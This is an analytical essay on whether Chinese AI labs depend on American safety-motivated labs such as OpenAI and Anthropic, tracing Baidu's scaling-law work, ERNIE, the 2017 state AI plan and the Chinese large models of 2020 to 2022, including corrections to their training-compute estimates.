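# Chinese AI firms at the frontier: fast followers or independent innovators

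## Who builds frontier AI in China, and what counts as following?

Chinese companies and research institutes have trained large AI models since about 2020, and their best models now come close to the best American ones. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The founders of both American companies set out to make advanced AI safe. Whether and how much their work also advanced Chinese AI is disputed.

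A common view is that Chinese developers are fast followers, meaning that they reproduce advances soon after others have shown them and seldom move first. An independent innovator would have reached comparable advances without another's example, methods or models. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (Huxiu, August 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argued that Chinese models were moving from follower-style competition to real competition at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models of the day. Judging such claims requires knowing who the developers are, roughly how their models work, and what one lab can take from another.

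### How the models work

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment (a "token") is, given the preceding text. It can produce an essay or a computer program by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the estimate. The estimates come from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

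In pretraining, the developer sets a network's parameters by having it predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Performance improves fairly predictably as compute rises, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. They measure compute in operations (FLOP) or in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) uses that figure as a yardstick in its survey of 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022.

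Parameter counts are a worse measure, largely because of a design called mixture of experts. Such a network contains many parallel sub-networks, and a small routing component selects only a few of them for each token, so most of the parameters are not used. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Developers can therefore raise the total parameter count with little extra compute. Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, had 10 trillion parameters, about 57 times as many as GPT-3, but by Ding and Xiao's figures Alibaba trained it with less than a fiftieth of the compute used for GPT-3.

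A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions well. Developers therefore train it further, often by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, people or an automatic check score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers can do this on a very large scale when the check is automatic, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is known. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer.

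A developer can keep a finished model's weights private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and adapt a model with open weights, although its training data usually stay private. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and it requires access only to those outputs. DeepSeek, for instance, used worked answers from its R1 model to train smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3, from the American company Meta (Meinhardt, Nong et al., *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

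### The Chinese developers

The oldest programmes belong to large technology companies. Baidu, which runs a search engine, makes the ERNIE models. Its 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from December 2021, was then the largest Chinese model without a mixture-of-experts design. Baidu's chief executive long argued for keeping models closed, but the company published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025. Alibaba, an online retailer and China's leading cloud provider, makes Qwen. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

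Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, trained its PanGu models on Ascend chips, which it designs itself. Ascend is one of the few Chinese alternatives to chips from the American company Nvidia. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, builds the Hunyuan models and, like Alibaba, has invested in both Moonshot and Zhipu. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also has a family of language models, but it may be better known abroad for Seedance, one of the most capable video generators.

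The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a nonprofit that brings together university scholars and company leaders. China's science ministry and the Beijing city authorities have sponsored it since 2018. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which the press reported as a single model ten times the size of GPT-3. Ding and Xiao point out that it was a series of separate models, and that no paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter system the press reported.

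Four start-ups complete the usual list:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its reasoning model R1 alarmed American investors in January 2025, and Meinhardt and colleagues find that it got that far with little or no direct state support.
- Zhipu, which now also uses the name Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. State entities are among its backers.
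- Moonshot makes Kimi. At the launch of K3 it described the model as the world's largest open-weight system, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and as close to Anthropic's Fable in performance, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).
- MiniMax has its own model family and, like Zhipu, trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

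The field is wider than these ten. In the summer of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects ranked 19 Chinese labs by their open releases alone. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. "China" is therefore a loose unit of analysis, since one lab may copy an American method in the same month that another publishes something new.

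Limited money and chips give many of these labs a reason to follow. Huxiu puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and American export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since October 2022. A lab that can run only a few large experiments benefits from letting others find out which ones work. The shortage also gives labs a reason to innovate, at least in ways that save compute. Meinhardt and colleagues link the Chinese preference for mixture-of-experts designs to this pressure.

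### Which American labs count as safety-motivated

In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In its 2018 Charter, it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. OpenAI was worried about a race but entered it because, according to the Charter, it believed that policy work and advocacy would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge itself.

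Anthropic's reasoning was similar. Several of its founders had worked out scaling laws and led the training of GPT-3. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the need for safety research on frontier systems was a major reason the company existed. It argued that some dangers may appear only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It conceded that this research might speed up the technology it was meant to make safe.

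It is unclear whether either company has lived up to its aim. Fortune found no mention of safety in OpenAI's current mission statement, and according to Index.vn, the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave out the pledge to stop competing. OpenAI still says that powerful systems must remain safe and under human control. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of leading early staff and investors to expect that the company would not push the frontier, and then pushing it. These complaints affect how much trust the companies deserve, but they matter little to the causal question, since a lab founded for the sake of safety may have sped up Chinese AI whether or not it later kept its promises.

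DeepMind is harder to classify. Its founders also cited safety, which would group it with OpenAI, but Google has owned it since 2014. Two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, tried to spin it out. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), they persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years, but Google kept the company. DeepMind counts as part of Google in what follows, mainly because it would presumably still have existed, funded by Google, without OpenAI and Anthropic.

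The answer depends partly on whether DeepMind is grouped with Google or with the safety-motivated labs. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. If DeepMind is grouped with Google, Gopher suggests that the frontier without OpenAI might not have been far behind the real one. Grouping DeepMind with the safety-motivated labs makes Google look weaker and China look more dependent on those labs. Gopher is imperfect evidence either way, because DeepMind finished it after GPT-3 was public.

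### Five forms of dependence

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that a lab can be open about some things and closed about others, including its source code, science, data, capabilities and goals. He was interested in what a lab should share, but a similar division gives five ways a lab can depend on what others share.

A lab can depend on others to show that something can be done. It then revises its beliefs, effort and budget, even if it learns nothing about the method. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, and Chinese labs rushed to release their own models. Anthropic has treated demonstration itself as a risk. It generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, and it is also wary of demonstrating capabilities,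 even without publishing the methods. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

A lab depends more heavily on others when it follows their recipe, the published knowledge needed to build a model (architecture, data, training method and settings). A recipe spares the follower many failed experiments, but it does not supply the compute or the engineering skill. Rethink Priorities found that Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful, explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, came 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Recipe dependence is easy to overstate, because two labs that have read the same earlier papers may arrive at the same idea separately. Recipes now also spread from China. DeepSeek, for example, published its technical report on R1 two days after the launch.

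A follower can download another developer's model weights and train the model further, without paying for the pretraining that the original developer has already funded. This is the largest saving available to a follower, but it is possible only when the developer publishes its weights.

A lab can still learn from a closed model through its outputs. It sends the model questions, collects the answers and distils them into a model of its own. This can pass on much of the stronger model's behaviour, but not the means of building its successor. Outsiders struggle to measure how much distillation takes place because the closed model's developer holds the best records of who asked what.

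Finally, a lab can adopt another lab's goal and attract the funding that comes with it. AGI is the obvious candidate, since it gives a founder both a research direction and a pitch to investors, recruits and officials. Gul regards AGI as more of an American pursuit and practical applications as more of a Chinese one. But Ding and Xiao describe BAAI as apparently China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at AGI. BAAI was founded in November 2018, a year and a half before GPT-3, so it cannot have got the goal from GPT-3. However, OpenAI had published its Charter some months earlier, so OpenAI could still have influenced BAAI.

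Evidence for one form of dependence is weak evidence for the others. Proof that a Chinese lab distilled an American model in 2025 would do little to explain why Chinese labs began training large models in 2020. A lab may also follow in one respect and lead in another, for example by using a training method it invented to pursue a goal it took from OpenAI.

### Depending on America without depending on OpenAI or Anthropic

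All five forms describe dependence on another lab, which need not be motivated by safety. Llama is the clearest case. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in the rush after ChatGPT, many Chinese labs built their models on Llama and its architecture. Those labs relied heavily on the American frontier for weights, but the weights came from Meta, a social-media company that was not founded to make AI safe. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered them comparable weights.

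A Chinese lab that downloaded Llama may still have depended indirectly on OpenAI, because Meta had followed OpenAI's demonstration and recipe. Meta's earlier OPT-175B was an open attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Measuring how much the safety-motivated labs advanced Chinese AI therefore requires estimating whether Google or Meta would have supplied the same demonstration, recipe or weights without them, and how much later. If Google would have shown the same thing a year after OpenAI did, then OpenAI's demonstration advanced Chinese AI by about a year at most, however closely Chinese labs were watching OpenAI.

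## What did Chinese labs have before GPT-3?

By May 2020, researchers at Baidu had measured how AI models improve with more data and estimated how large future models would need to be. Another Baidu team had built a Chinese counterpart to Google's leading language model. The government had also made AI a national priority. But no Chinese developer had trained a language model close to the size of GPT-3.

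### Baidu's scaling law

Baidu published a scaling law in December 2017, more than two years before OpenAI, which is often credited with discovering scaling laws. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reported on leading models in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They thought the search for better designs relied too much on luck, and that adding data and computation might be a safer route to progress.

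For each field they shuffled a large training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. They then searched for the model size that worked best on each subset and measured that model's error on examples it had not seen. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips (GPUs). In every field, the error followed a power law:

error = α · m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant that depends on the task and the model, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^β. For models that predict the next word, β was −0.066. Since 10^−0.066 is about 0.86, ten times as much text should cut the error by about 14%.

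| Task | β | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% |

Better designs lowered α but left β almost unchanged, so they gave a one-off gain, while extra data kept helping at the same rate. The best model size was also predictable. Ten times as much text called for a word model with about five times as many parameters. The law has limits, because a model with very little data can only guess, and some error will remain however much data it gets.

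In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, three of the same researchers (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) calculated what it would take to get close to the estimated limits of accuracy on the tasks. A model that predicted words would need 100 times as much data and 23.8 billion parameters. One that predicted single characters would need 146 billion parameters, close to GPT-3's 175 billion. One pass through the data would take the word model about 84 years on a single chip, but the researchers described how a leaner version could finish in about a week on 2,048 chips.

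Eight months before GPT-3, Baidu employees had published a roughly correct estimate of how large a frontier language model would be. They presented that size mainly as a problem for chip designers, and Baidu did not build the model.

### What OpenAI's version added

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., January 2020) cited the Baidu study as perhaps one of the two closest to it. One difference was that Baidu's language models were recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and are hard to spread across many chips, whereas OpenAI mainly used the Transformer. Google researchers had published that design in 2017, and it processes all the words of a passage in parallel.

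OpenAI also measured more relationships than Baidu, which had measured how error changed with the amount of data, searching for the best model size for each amount. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted separate laws relating error to parameters, data and compute, and a joint law for parameters and data. They could therefore recommend how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. A developer with ten times the compute, for example, should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much data.

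This advice favoured giant models much more than Baidu's results did. By Baidu's figures for word models, a model eight times as large would need about 20 times as much data, compared with about five times as much by OpenAI's. A lab that trusted OpenAI's law had a reason to build something like GPT-3 with the text it could already collect, while a lab that trusted Baidu's might have looked for more text first.

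Some of this would probably have appeared without OpenAI. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019), from a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already presented a joint law for model size and data. The team noted that Baidu's researchers had needed a search that took a great deal of computation to find their best models, and had offered no way to predict how a given model would perform. The team's formula could predict performance, with average errors under 5% when extrapolating from small models to larger ones. However, the largest language model tested had only 41 million parameters, and the formula did not cover how to divide a compute budget.

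It is also debatable whether Baidu's scaling work counts as Chinese. A Chinese company paid for it, but its Silicon Valley lab did the work, and the 2019 paper gives an address in Sunnyvale, California. The knowledge may have reached American labs more easily than Beijing. Dario Amodei was the lead author of Deep Speech 2, a Baidu speech recogniser that Hestness and colleagues used in their tests. He later co-wrote OpenAI's scaling paper and then co-founded Anthropic. Baidu's language team in Beijing did not cite the scaling study when it published its main model of 2019.

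### ERNIE and the influence of BERT

The Beijing team was following Google, which had released BERT in 2018. BERT is a Transformer trained to predict hidden words, 15% of those in a text, from the words on both sides, and to judge whether two sentences are adjacent. It is better suited to understanding text than to writing it, and developers usually train it further for a particular task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative.

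Baidu's first ERNIE model, ERNIE 1.0, appeared in April 2019. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wrote in *ERNIE* that BERT's masking had inspired it, and they gave it the same dimensions as the smaller version of BERT. Their main change was to also hide whole phrases and names during training. If only "Potter" is missing from "Harry Potter", a model can guess it from "Harry" without learning anything about the book. The problem is worse in Chinese, where BERT-style training hides single characters. With the whole name hidden, ERNIE had to work out "Harry Potter" from the mention of J. K. Rowling later in the sentence. Baidu supplied much of the training text from its own encyclopedia, news service and discussion forum.

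ERNIE 1.0 beat BERT on all five Chinese tests, by between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points. One of Baidu's side experiments also shows the effect of more data. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model trained on a tenth of the data scored 76.8% with ordinary masking and 77.6% with phrases and names masked as well. Using all the data raised the score to 78.4%, a gain of 0.8 points, the same as the gain from masking phrases and names.

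Phrase masking may not have been entirely new. *Revisiting Pre-Trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes it as similar to a method that researchers often credit to BERT's creators, although the original BERT paper did not include that method.

ERNIE 2.0 followed in July 2019. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained the model on seven exercises, introducing them gradually and mixing old ones with new so that it did not forget what it had learned. In one, the model put shuffled passages back in order, and in another it predicted which search results users had clicked on, using logs from a commercial search engine. The large version scored 83.6 on GLUE, a standard set of English language tests, against 80.5 for the large BERT. It also did better on most of these tests than XLNet, a newer American model.

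This was competitive research, not just a translation of an American model into Chinese. But the team kept BERT's dimensions to make the comparison fair, so the large ERNIE 2.0 had roughly 300 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary table. GPT-3 would have more than 500 times as many. Baidu's researchers knew of GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had announced in February 2019. In the first ERNIE paper, Sun and colleagues summarised it as a model that added task information to pretraining, and did not mention its size.

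### Microsoft Research Asia as a training ground

Much of China's research skill came through another American company. Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998. The lab, now called Microsoft Research Asia, trained many people who later held senior posts in Chinese AI. Wang Jian left it for Alibaba, where he founded the cloud-computing business. Zhang Hongjiang, one of the lab's early leaders, later chaired BAAI.

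The lab also did first-rate original research. In 2015, four of its researchers in Beijing invented the residual network, or ResNet, which lets signals skip over layers and so made it practical to train much deeper networks. Baidu used ResNets for the image tests in its scaling study and tested ERNIE on a Chinese name-recognition dataset that Microsoft Research Asia had published.

Chinese researchers could therefore learn to work at the frontier without leaving Beijing, and others learned in the United States. Yang Zhilin was lead author on XLNet while at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, before he founded Moonshot. These researchers owed a lot to Microsoft, Google and American universities, but their training did not depend on OpenAI, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

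### Did AlphaGo prompt the 2017 plan?

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, and the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage. On July 20 that year, the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

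The claim that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race, has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Three accounts that seem to confirm one another all go back to one New York Times report, in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said that the Go defeats played a role in its AI plan. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* relied on that report, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) cited it, and an article carried by CNAS (2017), an American think tank, cited the same two professors.

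The timing suggests that the plan's content did not come from AlphaGo. The State Council completed the text on July 8, about six weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, which is very little time to draft a national strategy. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) had already set out an agenda built around big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media analysis, human-machine hybrids and autonomous systems, and the same five themes run through the government's plan. Pan Yunhe went on to head the 27-member committee that advises on carrying out the plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

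Pan's article came out after the match with Lee, so the match could have influenced it. But Wu, Lu and colleagues, who helped prepare the plan, date it to 2015–2030 in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, which hints at an earlier start. Bureaucratic interests also mattered. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) argued that the science ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. AlphaGo most likely gave officials a vivid reason to fund an agenda that Chinese scientists were already promoting. Even if it had more influence than that, it came from a lab that Google owned.

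The plan did not point towards anything like GPT-3. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists eight areas of basic theory, including swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. Language processing is one of eight "key general technologies", with an emphasis on grammar, concepts and meaning. The State Council also wanted supercomputing centres for AI and better unsupervised learning, both of which would be useful for large language models, but these were two items in a very long list. Creemers and colleagues compared the plan to a letter to Santa and contrasted it with the Moon landing, which had one clear goal.

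Three years later the priorities had changed little. The state's first call for research projects for 2020 under the plan, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, began with the problem that neural networks needed too many labelled examples. It called for networks modelled on brain circuits that could learn from about a tenth as many. GPT-3 would soon make progress on the same problem through size, as it was large enough to pick up many new tasks from a handful of examples.

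### The missing ingredient

Knowledge was probably not the main obstacle. The Transformer was public, Baidu had its own scaling law, and OpenAI published one in January 2020. Text was not especially scarce either. Baidu trained the Chinese version of ERNIE 2.0 on about 15 billion tokens, compared with 23 billion in the dataset for OpenAI's scaling study. GPT-3 needed far more text, but OpenAI took most of it from the public web.

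Chips are a more serious candidate. Baidu trained the large ERNIE 2.0 on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Training GPT-3 on those 64 chips would have taken about 12 years at the best-case speed that Hestness and colleagues assumed for a similar chip. With 2,048 chips it would have taken about five months, and less with the faster low-precision arithmetic that Baidu already used. American export controls were still more than two years away, so a Chinese company could have bought that many chips. But it may have lacked experience of running so many together on one model, which would have taken time to gain even with enough money.

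Money probably did not limit the largest companies either. In 2017 Tencent opened an AI lab in Seattle, and Quartz reported that China's economic planning agency would fund a national deep-learning lab led by Baidu. University groups had less money and could not have afforded to build a model like GPT-3 without a sponsor.

The remaining explanation is that Chinese labs lacked enough confidence in scale to pay for a larger model before anybody had shown that it would work. This seems the best explanation, though it is inferred from what the labs did, since none of them published its reasons for not building a giant model. Some individuals may well have believed in scale. The Baidu researchers in California clearly did to some extent, and Tang Jie, who led BAAI's Wu Dao project, later said that he had the idea for the project in 2018. But no Chinese organisation had staked a large budget on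 scale by May 2020.

Very few American organisations had done so either, so it is hard to call this a specifically Chinese failing. The idea was also not unique to OpenAI. Hestness and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google researchers had already said they wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

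## Did GPT-3 set off China's large-model programmes of 2020 to 2022?

By the end of 2021, Chinese labs had built three dense language models larger than GPT-3 (a dense model uses all its parameters on every token). They had also built sparse (mixture-of-experts) models with more than a trillion parameters. GPT-3 was probably the main reason they built these models when they did. But the sparse models followed a Google design, and most of the Chinese models were trained much less than GPT-3.

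### The models and their compute

The first was CPM, a text generator from Tsinghua University and BAAI, which Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* places about six months after GPT-3. In March 2021, BAAI presented Wu Dao 1.0, a family of models that included CPM, and Alibaba and Tsinghua described M6, which works with both images and text. Alibaba's PLUG and Huawei's PanGu-α followed in April. Baidu's models grew from 10 billion parameters in July to 260 billion in December. Between those two months, the server manufacturer Inspur released Yuan 1.0. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua and Zhipu, followed in summer 2022.

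| Model | Date | Main developers | Parameters | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3,650 |
| CPM | December 2020 | Tsinghua, BAAI | 2.6 billion | 8 |
| M6 | March 2021 | Alibaba, Tsinghua | 100 billion, sparse | unknown |
| Wu Dao 1.0 | March 2021 | BAAI, Tsinghua | several models, up to 11.3 billion | unclear |
| PLUG | April 2021 | Alibaba | 27 billion | 420 |
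| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab | 207 billion | 600 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | BAAI, Tsinghua | 1.75 trillion, sparse | unknown |
| ERNIE 3.0 | July 2021 | Baidu | 10 billion | 260 |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | Alibaba | 10 trillion, sparse | 64 |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | 3,070 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | unclear |
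| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua, Zhipu | 130 billion | 3,610 |

The dates and sizes come mostly from Ding and Xiao, as do the compute figures for CPM, PLUG and M6-10T. The other Chinese compute figures follow from a standard approximation for dense models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, the usual figure for that model.

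The approximation shows that several of Ding and Xiao's entries need correcting. They concluded that some Chinese models matched or surpassed GPT-3's compute, and gave ERNIE 3.0 Titan and Yuan 1.0 as examples, but both used less compute than GPT-3.

Ding and Xiao give two figures for Titan's training compute: about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days in their text and 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 490 petaFLOP/s-days, in their table. The higher figure seems to come from mistaking GPT-3's compute for Titan's. To show how demanding large models are, *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates that 2,048 of Nvidia's V100 chips would need 28 days to train a model like GPT-3. Titan was still in training when Baidu reported its results, so even a correct figure from that time would have been provisional.

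Inspur's total for Yuan, 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, looks higher than GPT-3's because Inspur counted differently. To save memory, its software discarded intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) includes this repeated work, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Counted the same way as GPT-3, Yuan took about 3,070 petaFLOP/s-days, or 84% of GPT-3's total. That was still a serious attempt, using 2,128 graphics chips. Wu and colleagues also reported a lower training error than GPT-3's, but the two errors are hard to compare because the models were predicting text in different languages.

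Ding and Xiao's training-compute figure for GLM-130B is too low. They counted 96 chips, but Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) used 96 servers with eight chips each. The model has 130 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which took almost exactly as much compute as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao's figure for ERNIE 3.0 is also too low, by a factor of about 9,000, given the model's size and the 375 billion tokens they list.

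### PanGu-α's short training run

PanGu-α has 18% more parameters than GPT-3, and Huawei trained it on 2,048 of its own Ascend chips. According to Ding and Xiao, the team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, having used 796 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, less than a quarter of GPT-3's 3,650. That total matches an estimate by Wu and colleagues, who counted eight operations per parameter per token, whereas GPT-3's total counts six. Counting six for PanGu-α as well gives about 600 petaFLOP/s-days, or a sixth of GPT-3's total.

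The number of tokens used to train PanGu-α is uncertain. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) lists the number of training steps, the passages per step and the length of each passage, which multiply to about 409 billion tokens. A run of that length would have taken more compute than GPT-3. These figures may describe the planned schedule, because other evidence points to a shorter run. Clark (2021), a former policy director at OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, noted a week after the paper appeared that Huawei had used far fewer tokens than OpenAI. Inspur's estimate implies a little over 40 billion.

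Huawei had enough text (1.1 terabytes of Chinese, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3), but Ding and Xiao think it ran short of compute. That fits Zeng and colleagues' remark that they moved half the chips to other experiments partway through training. Alibaba had a similar problem with PLUG and cut its training from a planned 120 days to 35.

Zeng and colleagues described PanGu-α as under-trained, since its error was still falling when they stopped training. They ran their main language tests only on smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. For the full model, they reported samples of its writing and its error in predicting text, which was lower than that of the smaller versions. PanGu-α is therefore good evidence that Huawei wanted a Chinese GPT-3 and could run thousands of its own chips together, but weak evidence that it had built a model as good as GPT-3. Huawei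 later used PanGu-α's parameters as the starting point for a sparse model with 1.085 trillion parameters, which it trained on 329 billion tokens (*PanGu-Σ*, 2023).

### Wu Dao 2.0's 1.75 trillion parameters

When BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported that the model had broken the 1.6-trillion-parameter record held by Google's Switch Transformer. That comparison, like the Western press's comparison with GPT-3, is little evidence of how good the model was.

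Tsinghua KEG later explained that the developers had reached 1.75 trillion parameters by adding 480 experts to a dense model with 4.8 billion. The experts hold most of the parameters, but only a few of them process each token, so the computation per token stays fairly close to that of the original model, which needs about a thirty-sixth as much as GPT-3. The extra experts let the network store more, so it should outperform an ordinary 4.8-billion-parameter model, but it would be wrong to expect ten times GPT-3's ability.

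Chinese developers knew this at the time or soon afterwards. Tsinghua KEG wrote that mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense models of the same size. Sun and colleagues chose a dense design for Titan partly because they knew of no sparse model that had outperformed the dense ones. Wu and colleagues added that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used a sparse model to do tasks with only a few examples or none, the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

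BAAI did not test Wu Dao against GPT-3. In Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), a podcast interview, Tang Jie said this was because his team could not get access to OpenAI's model. He also said that the team had trained a model with 100 trillion parameters in June, but had stopped long before it finished learning. The aim was to prove that they could train a model of that size. At this scale, the parameter count mostly reflected what the supercomputer and its software could handle.

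Competition over model size faded in 2022. Ding and Xiao link this to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose developers found that more training data can matter as much as more parameters. Tsinghua KEG accepted this finding and concluded that GLM-130B should ideally have been trained on ten times as many tokens.

### What the developers said about GPT-3

Tang gave the clearest account of a Chinese lab's motives, describing three stages for his project. In the first, he said, "we follow GPT-3 and follow DALL-E" (OpenAI's image generator). In the second, his team would build something comparable to OpenAI's work, better in some parts and worse in others. In the third, it hoped to build the best models. He added that Chinese researchers were still learning from American and European experts.

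Tang's later slides fit that account. His 2024 presentation, *GLM*, sets his group's products beside OpenAI's: CogView beside DALL-E, CodeGeeX beside the programming model Codex, WebGLM beside WebGPT, and ChatGLM beside ChatGPT. He wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had revealed a generational gap. The slides are weaker evidence than the interview, because products are easy to line up in hindsight. But OpenAI's product came first in all four pairs, which would be a surprising coincidence if Tang's group had set its agenda independently.

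Other labs also named GPT-3 as the model to match. Zeng and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 and their own early experiments had inspired PanGu-α's basic design. Sun and colleagues opened their Titan paper by crediting GPT-3 with showing the potential of larger models. Tsinghua KEG called GPT-3 the pioneer and mainly compared GLM-130B's results with GPT-3's, although the group's stated goal was an accurate model in Chinese and English that anyone could download.

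Such statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers routinely cite the best-known work in their field and a comparison with GPT-3 made any project look important. Tang's remark deserves more weight because it went against BAAI's interests. Synced (2021), a site that covers AI research, had introduced Wu Dao 1.0 as China's first homegrown system of its kind, yet Tang, BAAI's project leader, described the first stage as following.

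Chinese developers were motivated by GPT-3's limits as well as by admiration for it. OpenAI sold access to the model over the internet but not in China, and it worked mainly in English. Zeng and colleagues and Tsinghua KEG both gave the limited access and the language as reasons to build their own. Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models became a strategic resource. Keeping the model closed probably made it harder to copy, but it also left the Chinese market unserved and created a patriotic argument for domestic funding.

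### How quickly the models appeared

Wu Dao officially started in the autumn of 2020, about four or five months after GPT-3 came out. Tang said in an interview that his team had started it "last October, or maybe September". The interview went out in January 2022, but he must have recorded it in 2021, because he spoke of 2018 as three years earlier. He must also have meant the autumn of 2020, since BAAI had released both versions of Wu Dao by June 2021. CPM came out a month or two after Wu Dao started, and PanGu-α followed within a year of GPT-3.

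The Chinese projects could move this fast partly because the organisations to do the work already existed. Ding and Xiao identify three state-sponsored labs that supported the projects: BAAI, Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng Lab. Local and national authorities had set up all three in 2017 and 2018. Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen took part in PanGu-α and later supplied Ascend chips for Titan. GPT-3 seems to have given existing institutions a specific thing to build.

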